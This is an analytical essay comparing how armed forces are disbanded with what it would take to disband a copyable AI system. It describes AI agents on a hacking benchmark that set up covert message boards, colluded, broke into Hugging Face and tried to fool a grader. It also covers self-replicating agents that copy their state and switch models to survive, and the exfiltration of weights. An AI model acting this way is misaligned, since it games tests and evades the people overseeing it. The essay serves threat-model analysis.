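# Why copyable AI systems cannot be disarmed the way soldiers can

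## What disarming a soldier means and what an AI model is made of

A ruler who disbands a corps of palace guards takes back its swords, dissolves its units and sends the men home. The swords are then in a locked armory and the men are in villages days away, so the guard no longer exists as a fighting force. Retiring an AI model looks similar, because the company stops running it on its servers and users can no longer reach it, but the model itself is a file that stays on disk.

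Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public table of retirement dates, requests to a retired model fail (the program gets a "not found" error). The date applies only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud set their own schedules, so a model can disappear from one platform while it still runs on another. Anthropic also still has the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, so that it can make past models available again. A retired model can even stay in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but announced in *An update on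 our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying subscribers of its chat service could keep using it.

Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, so this was routine. But a developer that had come to fear a model would presumably also start by taking it off the servers. Soldiers are a useful comparison because governments have long experience disbanding dangerous armed forces and have documented how they do it.

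### Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration

The most detailed modern procedure comes from the United Nations, which helps disband armies and rebel groups, usually after civil wars. Twenty-seven UN bodies jointly wrote the Integrated DDR (disarmament, demobilization and reintegration) Standards (United Nations, *The IDDRS*). The official definitions of the three terms come from a 2005 note by the Secretary-General, and the United Nations' *Briefing Note for Senior Managers* (2019) repeats them.

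*Disarmament* is the collection, documentation, control and disposal of the weapons, ammunition and explosives that combatants, and often civilians, hold. The United Nations' *IDDRS 4.10 Disarmament* (2022) describes how to disarm fighters one at a time. The fighter's commander identifies him and security officials search him. He unloads his weapon under supervision, hands it over and gets a receipt that records his name, the date and place, the type of weapon, its serial number and whether it works. Planners should allow 15 to 20 minutes per person, so 10,000 fighters would take about 2,500 to 3,300 hours at a single desk. The officials end up with a list that pairs weapons with people, which they can compare with a survey of the group's arsenal that they made beforehand.

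The list tends to be incomplete. According to United Nations guidance, fighters generally regard a rifle as their own but a howitzer as the group's, so a process built around individuals may never bring in the heavy weapons. Some groups also hold back men and arms until the last stages as insurance.

*Demobilization* is the formal and controlled discharge of active combatants from an armed force or group. According to the United Nations' *IDDRS 4.20 Demobilization* (2023), the discharge is meant to separate members from military command and control and turn them into civilians. Each member receives a discharge document and from then on officially counts as a civilian. Some fighters go home without going through this process, which the UN calls self-demobilization. They may be equally harmless, but nobody has a record of them.

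*Reintegration* is the process by which former combatants gain civilian status and lasting employment and income. It has no fixed end date, unlike the short-term help with food, clothes or cash ("reinsertion") that a fighter gets for up to a year after discharge. Reintegration exists because people still have their military skills and old comrades after the other two steps. Armed groups shape their members through training, initiation rituals and shared combat, and people who leave may miss the purpose and the company. The United Nations' *IDDRS Framework* warns that former fighters become vulnerable to re-recruitment without lasting support.

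UN disarmament programs are voluntary. They presuppose a ceasefire or peace agreement, some trust in the peace process, parties willing to take part and a minimum of security. A ruler who abolishes a guard because he fears it may have none of these, so the UN procedure is closer to the best case for disbanding soldiers than to the typical one.

### What disbanding takes for granted

When the procedure works, it works because of facts about bodies and objects so obvious that a manual hardly needs to mention them.

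A soldier is one body in one place, so an official can process him at a desk. Once he leaves the barracks, no copy of him remains there.

Only one person can hold a given weapon at a time. Economists call such goods "rivalrous". If a guardsman hands in his sword, the guard has one sword fewer, and officials can lock it up or melt it down. This is also why serial numbers are worth recording, since each number refers to exactly one object.

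Trained soldiers take a long time to replace. A recruit needs months of drill before he is much use, and becoming an experienced guardsman takes years. A commander who has lost his corps can't quickly replace it, even if he has plenty of money and swords.

Finally, scattered soldiers are slower to act together, because fifty men in fifty villages need messengers, a meeting place and somebody to give orders. This is the least reliable of the facts even for humans, since former comrades remember each other and have telephones, which is why the UN worries about re-recruitment.

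### The parts of an AI model

An AI model consists of its *weights*, which are the numbers it learns in training, and the code to run them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, is a useful example because anyone can download its weights, whereas leading American companies do not usually publish theirs. It has 671 billion weights, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running the model. The compact format that the guide uses by default stores each weight in about one byte, which makes a file of 671 gigabytes. Baseten's *How multi-node inference works for massive LLMs like DeepSeek-R1* gives the same size. A file of that size fits on a portable hard drive, and anyone who copies it has the whole model, while the previous holder loses nothing.

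A *checkpoint* is a saved version of the weights. Developers save many during training, partly to avoid losing weeks of work in a crash. So "the weights" of a model usually means a set of related files, including the released version.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working on its own task. More instances don't require more files on disk, because a server loads the weights into memory once and can then work on many tasks at the same time, with a separate text for each. In September 2026 OpenAI set a single internal model to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the model proved that in three dimensions the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 agents worked at once and needed 88 hours. They all used the same set of weights, so OpenAI could run as many instances as a good-sized division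 has soldiers without training each one separately.

What turns an instance into an agent is the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act (run a program, say, or send an email). *Agent state* is the collection of prompts, memory files and settings that give a particular agent its goals and character. It is separate from the weights and usually tiny next to them. Two agents can run on identical weights and behave quite differently because one has notes from three weeks of work on a payroll system and the other has a blank page. (Which of these copies count as one system is a harder question than it looks, and a matter for later.)

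*Compute* means the chips and power that a model needs to run. DeepSeek-R1's file fits in a coat pocket, but the machine that runs it at full size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Baseten found that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard unit in data centers, does not have enough memory to run the model, and recommends joining two of these servers. The default setup in the vLLM guide is eight H200s, a later chip with more memory.

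A developer can run more copies of an AI model without training it again, whereas an army has to train each additional soldier. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives the example of a developer that uses 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and another 10^26 to run copies of it. If the developer uses a further 10^26 operations to run the model, the number of copies and their total output both double without any more training.

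Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI could run enough AI instances to do the work of about 7 million people, on the tasks that AI could do at the time. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Epoch AI divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that it estimated OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day by the number of tokens in a person's working day. Nobody really knows the second number. Basing it on the speed of human thought gives about 80 million workers, while basing it on measured software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Both methods give more workers than the 2.1 million people employed by the world's biggest employer.

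### Soldier and model side by side

| What disbanding relies on | Soldier | AI model | Does it hold for software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body in one place | He is in the barracks or he is at home | The same weights can be on many disks and run in many data centers at once | No |
| What one holder has, another lacks | Handing in a sword leaves the guard one sword short | Copying the weights leaves the original where it was | No for weights; yes for compute |
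| Replacement takes years | A new guardsman has to go through training | A new instance starts once a server has the weights and room to run them | No, as long as one copy of the weights survives |
| A scattered unit cannot act together | Men in distant villages need messengers and a meeting place | Instances in distant data centers can exchange messages over a network | No, unless somebody cuts the connection |

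The condition in the row on replacement is important. If every copy of the weights and every usable checkpoint were gone, the developer would have to spend months and a great deal of money training the model again, and the model would start to be hard to replace, like a corps of guards. If one copy is left, replacing the model takes only as long as loading a file and finding the chips.

DeepSeek's daily routine shows how little it means to stop instances when the weights remain. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's account of its service, in which all of the machines serve users during the day, when demand is high, and DeepSeek moves some of them to research and training at night. A large part of the instances stop every evening and are running again the next day, whereas a general could not bring back a discharged regiment so easily.

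Reintegration helps discharged soldiers resettle and find work. It has no obvious counterpart for an AI model, because nobody is left to resettle when an instance is stopped. The file the instance ran from remains, and an operator can start another instance from it whenever a server is free.

### Compute still behaves somewhat like a weapon

Compute is the exception in the table. A chip is a physical object in one place. While it is being used for one job, it is unavailable for another, and if someone takes it, the previous owner has one chip fewer. Outsiders can also estimate the stockpile, much as UN officers survey a rebel group's arsenal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes public estimates of how much AI computing capacity exists, who owns it and, for five leading developers, how much they use.

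Compute also limits how large a force one set of weights can become. The OpenAI run on the Navier–Stokes equations cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, so a bill of a few million dollars works out at a few dollars per agent per hour. That is cheap for a mathematician's work, but a model without chips or money couldn't run 10,000 agents. The limit is tighter if each instance needs more compute to do its job well. *Inference scaling* means using more compute on each request to get a better answer, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that a developer who relies on it may be able to serve fewer copies of a model at once.

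The comparison to a weapon has limits, though. A sword has one use, but the chips that could run a dangerous model also run customer service and weather forecasts, so nobody is going to collect and destroy them all. They are also widely spread, with most AI compute probably outside the top labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI also notes that the number of AI chips can double in a year, which no human population can do.

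*On model weight preservation* asks how far Anthropic's promise to keep its old weights should reach. It imagines an AI that turns out to have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to build biological weapons, so the company has to shut it down quickly. The essay argues that keeping the weights after that could be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them or the AI itself might move them out. Suppose the company instead stops every instance, cancels every account and password through which the model could act, and erases every copy of the weights that it knows about. Has it disbanded the model in the way a ruler disbands a guard, and if not, what is still missing?

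## How armed corps were disbanded and what survived of them

A disbanded guard can regroup even after its swords are locked up and its men are sent to distant villages, because the men keep their training and often stay in touch. A ruler can make regrouping hard, and some rulers have done this much better than others.

### Septimius Severus and the Praetorian Guard, 193

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor and had its own camp in the capital. On March 28, 193, according to the Greek historian Herodian (2.5), guardsmen who wanted to loot as they had in an earlier reign rushed into the palace and killed the emperor, Pertinax. They sold the throne to a senator named Didius Julianus. Septimius Severus, a general with an army from the Danube provinces, marched on Rome to take the throne. By early June, Julianus was dead and Severus had camped near the city.

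Severus still had to deal with the Guard, which had murdered one emperor and abandoned another. According to Herodian (translated 1961), in *Herodian 2.13*, he first wrote privately to the Guard's officers and promised them rich rewards if they persuaded their men to obey. Then he sent an open letter to the camp, telling the guardsmen to leave their weapons behind, as they always did when they escorted an emperor to a festival, and come out to swear loyalty to him. He let them expect to keep their posts.

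The guardsmen arrived in holiday uniform, carrying laurel branches. While they were cheering, Severus's soldiers surrounded them, under orders not to wound anyone. Severus told the guardsmen that they deserved a thousand deaths but that he would let them live. His soldiers tore off their ceremonial swords, belts, uniforms and insignia and drove them away naked. He swore to execute any of them he later found within a hundred miles of Rome.

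The guardsmen might run back to the camp and arm themselves, so he also sent picked soldiers ahead through other streets to seize the weapons there and shut the men out.

Cassius Dio tells the story a little differently in *Roman History* (translated 1927). Dio, a Roman senator, watched Severus enter the city shortly afterwards. In his version, Severus executed the guardsmen who had taken part in the murder and banished the others, who still had arms and horses to give up when the soldiers surrounded them. The two accounts contradict each other about the weapons, and this part of Dio's history survives only in a later summary. In both, Severus lured the Guard into the open, surrounded it, disarmed it and sent it away from Rome.

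The guardsmen lost their arms, pay, camp and access to the emperor, but they kept their training and still knew each other. Neither historian says what they did after they scattered, so these accounts don't show whether any of them tried to regroup. They would have had to do so a hundred miles from the palace and without an armory, while Severus had an army in the city.

Severus re-created the Guard almost at once because he wanted a bodyguard too. Dio reports that he filled it with soldiers from all the legions, whereas earlier emperors had recruited guardsmen only from Italy, Spain, Macedonia and Noricum (roughly modern Austria). According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he apparently kept the Guard's two commanders to reward their loyalty during the handover. Dio complained that the new rule ruined the young men of Italy, who turned to banditry and gladiatorial fighting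 once the Guard no longer took them. He was writing about would-be recruits, not the discharged men, but governments still have a similar worry about people who suddenly lose a military career.

### Mahmud II and the Janissaries, 1826

The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II used far more violence to disband the Janissaries than Severus had used on his guard, and he was far less at ease afterwards. The Janissaries were an infantry corps with great political power in Istanbul and close ties to its trades. Their uprising in 1808 had endangered his life, and for years after it they mocked him on street posters as a coward and a liar. *Chasing Janissary Ghosts* (Sunar, 2022) describes how he got rid of them and how he behaved afterwards.

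Sultan Mahmud had prepared for years. In late May 1826 he announced a military reform, the Janissaries rebelled, and on June 15 his troops fired cannons at them and their barracks. The rebellion lasted less than a day, and the last stand in Istanbul took no more than an hour. The barracks burned, officials executed the ringleaders on the spot, and Mahmud abolished the corps.

Nobody knows how many Janissaries died. OnWar, a reference site on wars, gives estimates of 4,000 to 10,000 for the day itself and reports that most sources settle on 4,000 to 6,000, with thousands more believed killed elsewhere in the empire. Even the narrower range deserves some caution, because much of the story goes back to the sultan's official historians. The Bilkent University thesis *Rethinking Vaka-i Hayriye (the Auspicious Event)* (2002) criticizes modern scholars for taking those historians at face value.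 (The "Auspicious Event" is the Ottoman name for the destruction of the corps, which gives some idea of the slant.)

Many former Janissaries survived, particularly those who had stayed out of the uprising, and continued to work as craftsmen and shopkeepers. Mahmud feared them from the first day. His senior officials lived and worked in tents in a palace courtyard for more than two months, with artillery at the main gate. The Janissaries had also policed the city, so after their abolition residents had to stand night watch in their own neighborhoods for two weeks.

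The government let former Janissaries join the new army, partly because it needed soldiers quickly and partly to pacify them. It soon had second thoughts, and when agents reported that many of them had ended up in one battalion, it moved that battalion to the Dardanelles and split its members among several warships.

In October 1826, four months after the abolition, officials discovered what they took to be a plot to revive the corps. They arrested 29 people: eight soldiers of the new army, six marines, nine former Janissaries and six civilians. The idea had started with Ahmed, a former Janissary and dervish who sold pipe bowls. His apprentice, who was also a soldier, complained to him about beatings in the new army. Ahmed replied that his own religious teacher had foreseen the return of the Janissaries. The teacher had also prophesied that twelve thousand dervishes with halberds would arrive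 from Mecca, and he had already been wrong about two dates. The apprentice told other soldiers about the Janissaries' predicted return, and some of them told marines.

Sunar traces how the idea spread through ties among the men. Some shared a trade, a home town or a neighborhood, and others belonged to Ahmed's religious order. Most of the accused former Janissaries had served in the same regiment, the 75th. The men met in coffeehouses, which the sultan had banned because of their links to the corps, but many of these had reopened, sometimes because the owners bribed officials.

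The new army kept ten cannons at its headquarters, and Ahmed had nails ready to spike them. Guards controlled the city gates, so the plotters expected to have to open them or break them down. Two of the plotters each promised to bring 200 to 300 supporters.

Sunar doubts there was much substance to any of this. The promises were probably boasts, and the grand vizier got his confessions through torture. Foreign newspapers made the affair sound more dangerous. Executed Today's *1826* quotes a London *Times* report that former Janissaries inside the new army had planned to bring live ammunition to a review and shoot their commanders. Sunar found no indication that the accused soldiers had been Janissaries, although they were in close contact with men who had. The plan had spread partly through hometown ties, and it leaked the same way, when an artillery soldier from the plotters' home town heard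 about it and told a corporal.

The government still condemned 18 of the 29 to death and expelled some 800 people from Istanbul. After an even flimsier "plot" in the Balkans, it turned on former Janissary officers who had received honorary titles for cooperating with the abolition. According to a later official historian, it executed 76 of them. In five months of 1827 it sentenced another 209 former Janissaries, 60 to death and 149 to exile. When a Russian army approached the capital in 1829, men injured themselves trying to remove their regimental tattoos, including one who was by then the captain of an Ottoman warship. The alleged plots stopped only after 1830.

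It is hard to say how much of this was necessary. A plot may never have gone beyond talk because the corps was finished, or because the cannons, guarded gates and executions had made it too dangerous to act.

### The Iraqi army, 2003

Mahmud watched his former soldiers obsessively, but the occupiers of Iraq dismissed an entire army without arranging to keep track of it. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2003), the American-led administration that governed the country after the invasion, issued Order Number 2 on May 23, 2003. The order dissolved the army, navy and air force, the Republican Guard, the intelligence services, Saddam Hussein's bodyguards, several militias, and the ministries of defense and information. It cancelled all ranks, released all conscripts and dismissed everyone who had worked for these bodies. It backdated the dismissals to April 16, by which time many soldiers had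 presumably gone home.

Dismissed employees were to get a termination payment, but the Authority would set the amount later. Senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath party would get nothing, and the order treated every officer ranked colonel or above as a senior member unless he could show otherwise. The most experienced commanders therefore had less to gain than other dismissed employees from cooperating with the new arrangement.

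The order required anyone holding property of the dissolved bodies, including weapons, to look after it, report it to the coalition and hand it over, and it threatened punishment for keeping or hiding it. But it set up no collection points, did not tell the soldiers to assemble anywhere, and did not provide for a register of the men or their arms. In UN terms, the soldiers were discharged without the controlled part of demobilization, and disarmament depended largely on their honesty. A soldier who went home with a rifle could keep it as long as nobody reported him, and he still knew where to find the men he had served with.

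By September the Coalition Provisional Authority needed armed Iraqis again. According to its list of orders, it created an Iraqi Civil Defense Corps and a guard service for public facilities early that month, and amended Order Number 2 on September 13. Severus, by contrast, had a loyal army with him on the day he dismissed the Guard, so he could replace the men immediately.

Critics have called the order the worst American mistake made just after Saddam's fall and one of the main causes of the rise of Islamic State, according to Akarinohon's encyclopedia article *Coalition Provisional Authority Order 2*. The article adds that Jay Garner, a retired American general, and military planners had seen before the war how dangerous complete demobilization could be in a country with high unemployment and poor security. The claim about Islamic State is hard to test because so much else went wrong in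 Iraq in those years. The order's wording supports a more modest criticism, that it took away the soldiers' pay and status but did little to separate them from their weapons or from each other.

### Which Colombian militias took up arms again

Three famous cases can't show how often disbanded fighters take up arms again. Colombia offers better evidence, because dozens of right-wing militias demobilized there in the 2000s after a deal with the government, and researchers could follow the groups and their members for years.

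In *Organized Violence after Civil War*, Sarah Zukerman Daly compares 37 of these militias. Roughly half remilitarized within five years, by which she means that they re-enlisted their fighters, revived their chain of command and went back to massacres, extortion and driving people from their homes. According to an excerpt from the book in HuffPost, *Will Peace with the FARC End Violence in Colombia?* (2016), she spent a year and a half in the field and interviewed more than 300 people, including former fighters, victims, soldiers and politicians. She also used eleven surveys and the locations of 29,000 violent events between 1964 and 2013.

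Daly attributes this to where the groups had recruited. Members of local groups, which had recruited where they fought, went on living near each other after demobilizing, and the groups stayed cohesive. Members of nonlocal groups, which had recruited elsewhere, tended to disperse. Daly told the Kellogg Institute, a research center at the University of Notre Dame, that local groups next to other local groups were likely to give up violence, while those next to nonlocal groups tended to remilitarize powerfully. She said nonlocal groups were more likely to remilitarize only weakly.

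The reason has to do with the balance of power between neighboring militias. If both stay cohesive, demobilizing gives neither much advantage over the other, and any bargain between them can hold. If one dissolves while the other could reassemble within days, the second has an opening to take over and the first can no longer stop it. This is why Daly advised the Colombian government either to break up all armed units equally and immediately establish a state presence in their territory, or to keep them all equally intact.

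Some of the most cohesive groups she studied became peaceful, which shows that an organization can survive demobilization without using violence again. These groups ran for office, turned into nongovernmental organizations, settled local disputes and regulated business. For some time they could also have gone back to fighting, and she describes them in this period as equipped with "silenced guns". But 37 militias in one country is a small sample for a theory that involves several combinations of neighbors, so the exact pattern may not hold in other wars.

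### Which former fighters went back to crime

The best-known Colombian study of individual ex-fighters is Kaplan and Nussio's *Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (2018). They matched a representative survey of former guerrillas and paramilitaries with police records so they did not have to rely on self-reports. According to The Society Pages (2016), a sociology site, the survey covered 1,485 men and women in 2008, the police records ran to June 2012, and the researchers added 98 interviews. They used event history analysis, which estimates what makes an arrest come sooner or later. About 20 percent of Colombia's former fighters had engaged in illegal activity since demobilizing.

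Former fighters were more likely to offend if they had joined an armed group for personal motives, had antisocial personality traits or lived near criminal groups. Those with strong family ties, children or more schooling were less likely to offend, while unemployment made surprisingly little difference. Around 90 percent of former fighters had left their groups without finishing high school, and about a fifth of the sample later finished it. According to Colombia Reports' *Education key to keep Colombia’s ex-combatants on the straight and narrow* (2016), those with a diploma were 44 percent less likely to commit crimes. The diploma may not explain the whole difference, since people who complete years of evening classes were perhaps less likely to offend anyway.

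Daly reached a similar conclusion about unemployment in a separate survey with the political scientists Laura Paler and Cyrus Samii, summarized in Good Authority (2016). They interviewed 1,158 former fighters, some of them in prison, in 47 municipalities in 2013 and 2014. The attorney general's records showed that 11 percent had been involved in crime. Adding answers from a confidential questionnaire raised the share to 24 percent, so official records had missed more than half of the offenders. The researchers found no evidence that joblessness, depression or trauma led people back to crime. Former fighters who stayed close to their old comrades, and above all to their old commanders, had a clearly higher risk, especially of violent crime.

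This could have other explanations. Men who want to commit crimes may look up their old comrades, who know how to do it, or comrades may live in the same places and respond to the same opportunities. Vásquez-Cortés (2024), in *Peer Effects and Recidivism*, found a way to separate these explanations with records on more than 16,000 former paramilitaries, about 15 percent of whom had been arrested since demobilizing. He counted two men as linked if they had held the same rank in the same subunit for at least a year.

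In the model, a man's criminal activity depends on how well crime pays where he lives, plus β times the average criminal activity of his wartime comrades. To measure β, Vásquez-Cortés used changes in the world price of gold, which have causes unrelated to Colombian paramilitaries. Most gold mines in Colombia have no permit, and armed groups extort them and guard the smuggling routes. When the price rises, crime becomes more profitable near the illegal mines and stays about as profitable elsewhere.

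Suppose a man lives far from any mine, while several men from his old unit live next to one. A higher gold price creates no new opportunity near his home, so if he is arrested more often when the price rises, his comrades are the likely reason. If η is the effect of gold near a man's own home and θ is the effect of gold near his comrades' homes, the strength of the peer effect is β = θ / (θ + η).

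Vásquez-Cortés found a sizable peer effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in the arrests of wartime comrades was associated with about 0.48 more arrests, compared with about 0.38 for a one-standard-deviation rise in the local gold shock. The effect came mostly from crimes that take several people, as one would expect if old comrades recruit each other. He concentrated on people caught in the act to reduce the risk of measuring police effort instead. The arrests date from 2013 to 2016, six to ten years after the militias demobilized, and many of the men lived in different municipalities by then.

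Kaplan and Nussio's finding on unemployment can also be true. A lack of legal work may not push many people into crime, even if a sudden chance of illegal profit draws in some who have trusted accomplices. These figures include people who sold drugs or kept an illegal gun, so they are not rates of return to war. Most former fighters in all three studies had no recorded or reported crime.

Oppenheim also surveyed 1,485 former members of Colombian armed groups and found that the bonds people form inside such groups are associated with weaker relationships to political institutions and civil society many years after they leave. *Returning to the Fight*, a study of people who had left terrorist groups, found that connections to associates still involved in terrorism made a return more likely. Rates of return were relatively high, except where an entire group had chosen to disarm together. That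 exception fits Daly's peaceful militias, whose members stayed in touch and took their organization into civilian life.

### Why disbanding can still work

Even though training and friendships survive this well, disbanding an armed force works when getting it back together takes a long time, is hard to hide and is dangerous for those who try. The authorities then have a good chance of noticing an attempt and stopping it before the force can fight again.

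Distance and lost weapons delay a disbanded corps that tries to re-form. A guardsman a hundred miles from Rome needed several days to walk back, and he needed a sword when he got there. The attempt is also visible, because the men have to gather somewhere. The October plotters in Istanbul had to talk to dozens of people in coffeehouses, and it took only one of them to report the plan. The danger is greatest for whoever moves first, because the first few men at a meeting place are easy to arrest and can't be sure that anyone else will come. Many former soldiers would perhaps join a revived corps that was already large, but few want to start one.

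These obstacles also weaken over time. A banished man can come back quietly after a few years, new weapons can replace the old ones, and guards at the gate get bored. Mahmud kept up his precautions for about four years, and innocent people suffered terribly because of them. In Iraq the order itself created hardly any obstacles, and in Colombia some militias regrouped easily because their members had never left the area.

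Soldiers are therefore harder to disarm for good than a simple contrast with software suggests. For an AI system, it is useful to ask which parts someone would have to remove to make its return about as slow, visible and costly as re-forming a disbanded corps.

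## What would have to be removed to disband an AI system

Disbanding an AI system means removing its running instances, the weights on the servers, the checkpoints and backups, any models developers have made from it, the agent state, and the recipe for training it again. Removing only one of these usually leaves enough to bring the system back. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a useful case because OpenAI removed some of these before and after it and left others in place.

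From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave each other messages. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI.)

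The agents mostly wanted to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its exercises are impossible, and agents given these looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they spent days on ways to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

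### Instances, weights and backups

A developer that stops only the running instances keeps everything it needs to start them again. The work of the stopped instances can survive too. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the agents, but they don't know which. The attack faded, but the stopped agents had left their findings and tools on the board, and by July 13 another agent was coordinating the remaining agents. Later, a new set of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had worked out.

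Work that outlasts the instances doing it is also normal in legitimate projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) over nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents shared one body of code, so the project lost very little when any single session ended.

Taking the weights off the servers goes further, because nobody can start a new instance until someone loads them again. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran one internal research model, which OpenAI told the investigators it had since "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted." Whoever holds the encryption key still has the whole model. Most of the other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public and kept in service. The investigators used it to read the transcripts, and they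 list as a limitation that it could have misled them.

If a developer deletes every copy of the finished weights but forgets a checkpoint from a week before the end of training, someone who finds it has to repeat only that last week. An early checkpoint can also be more dangerous than the finished model. Developers usually do much of the safety training late, so a checkpoint saved before that stage may have most of the model's abilities and few of its restraints. Backups are easier to overlook than checkpoints because storage systems often make them automatically, and the people who trained the model may not know where they all are.

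### Models made from the model

Developers often use one model to make another. In *fine-tuning*, they take existing weights and train them a little further on new material, for example to make a general model good at legal work. The result is a separate file that is still very close to the original. Deleting the original does nothing to it. (Some methods save only a small file of changes, which is useless without the original weights, so in that case deleting the original does disable the descendant.)

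*Distillation* is harder to trace. A developer has one model write a large number of answers, then trains another model to produce similar ones. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, which it had made by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on text written by R1. None of the six contains R1's weights, so if every copy of R1 were deleted, they would still run and would keep a good part of its skill at mathematics and programming.

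Deleting an AI system doesn't remove the models trained on its outputs, just as the recruits a guardsman trained are still in the army after he is dismissed. A developer can't find all of these descendants by searching its disks for copies of a file, because it needs to know which models learned from which outputs. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the internal model would have contributed to public models, for instance by writing training data for them.

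How much of a dangerous trait a student model learns from its teacher probably depends on the trait. A student trained on mathematical proofs will learn to write proofs, but it may or may not learn its teacher's habit of cheating on tests. A developer that deleted a model because of that habit would have to test each of the model's descendants for it.

### An agent made of text files

An agent's state can survive without the model it started on. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, turns a language model into a personal agent that can keep working on long tasks. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, contain the character and instructions that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The weights of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, take up about 13 million times as much space.

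Suppose a woman tells her agent to make a copy of itself. The agent uses her account with a cloud company to rent a small server, installs OpenClaw on it, copies its text files across and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same character and roughly the same aims. The model's weights have not been copied, because both agents send their requests over the internet to a model that a company runs.

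An agent that spreads like this is a *personality self-replicator*. It could become possible much earlier than self-exfiltration of weights, since uploading a few pages of text takes about a second and needs no special skill. The agent also isn't tied to one model. If a company retires the model or refuses the agent's requests, someone can change a setting to send the requests to a different model, and the agent may be able to do this itself. The new model could have open weights, in which case no company can withdraw it from everyone who has downloaded it. The agent then continues with its old instructions and memories.

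The copies would also become different from one another, because agents edit their own files as they work. Versions that are better at finding free servers or earning money would leave more copies. After a while, most of the surviving agents would be good at spreading, even if nobody had designed them to be.

There are good reasons to treat this as less serious than escaped weights. The agent can do only what its current model can do, and someone has to pay for the requests. In early 2026 only the most capable models could keep an agent going for long, so a few companies could have cut off most such agents by refusing to serve them. Refusing service will help less as open models improve. For now, the likely damage is closer to that of a computer virus, mainly scams, spam and wasted computing power.

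Removing the agent state while keeping the weights also works badly, and OpenAI happened to try it just before the attack. On July 4, an internal store of software packages failed because agents in earlier tests had put too much traffic through it. The agents had also been using the store to leave each other messages. OpenAI paused some tests, investigated, and on July 6 switched to a fresh copy of the store, which according to OpenAI erased all the messages. The next agents started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7 with none of the old messages, and within about 20 hours some of them were exchanging messages in the new store.

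### The training recipe

If a developer removed all the weights, descendants and notes, it would still have the training data, the code, a record of which settings worked, and engineers who remember the rest. If it trained the model again, the new weights would differ because training starts from random values, but the new model would probably have similar abilities.

A replacement model might have the same faults. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the attack had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigation did not cover where this habit came from, but if training produced it, a model trained the same way is likely to acquire it again. Severus had a similar problem, since he replaced the men in the Guard but it was still a powerful armed corps close to the emperor.

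Destroying only the recipe leaves the existing model intact. It might delay a successor, but probably not by much, because much of any recipe is in published papers or known to people who can change employers.

### Which copies count as one system

All of this assumes agreement on what "the system" is. A corps of soldiers is easy to identify, because each soldier is one person and the corps is whoever is on its rolls. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how quickly counting becomes difficult with software. It describes a hypothetical family whose AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and a network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI comes to the house, because one of these agents has routed the family's traffic through a defense contractor's network. Some of the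 agents no longer exist, and the others deny having done it.

Arbel and colleagues use the term *thin identity* for the link between an AI's action and a responsible human. *Thick identity* means sorting the AIs themselves into agents, each with a stable and coherent set of goals. They argue that the law will need both, because the people who build and use AI agents can't foresee or watch everything the agents do. Their test is how the agents behave, so nobody has to settle whether an AI is conscious.

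Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the test. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat the pair as one agent and punish both.

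Copies of one set of weights could be like either pair. They may be separate agents, because each instance has its own task, instructions and memory, and the weights alone may not be enough to make an agent with coherent goals. Even perfect copies could be separate if their goals are *indexical*, meaning that the agent must achieve them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend gets to the top. An AI with goals like that would gain nothing by sending a copy of its weights out of the building, because the copy's success wouldn't count as its own.

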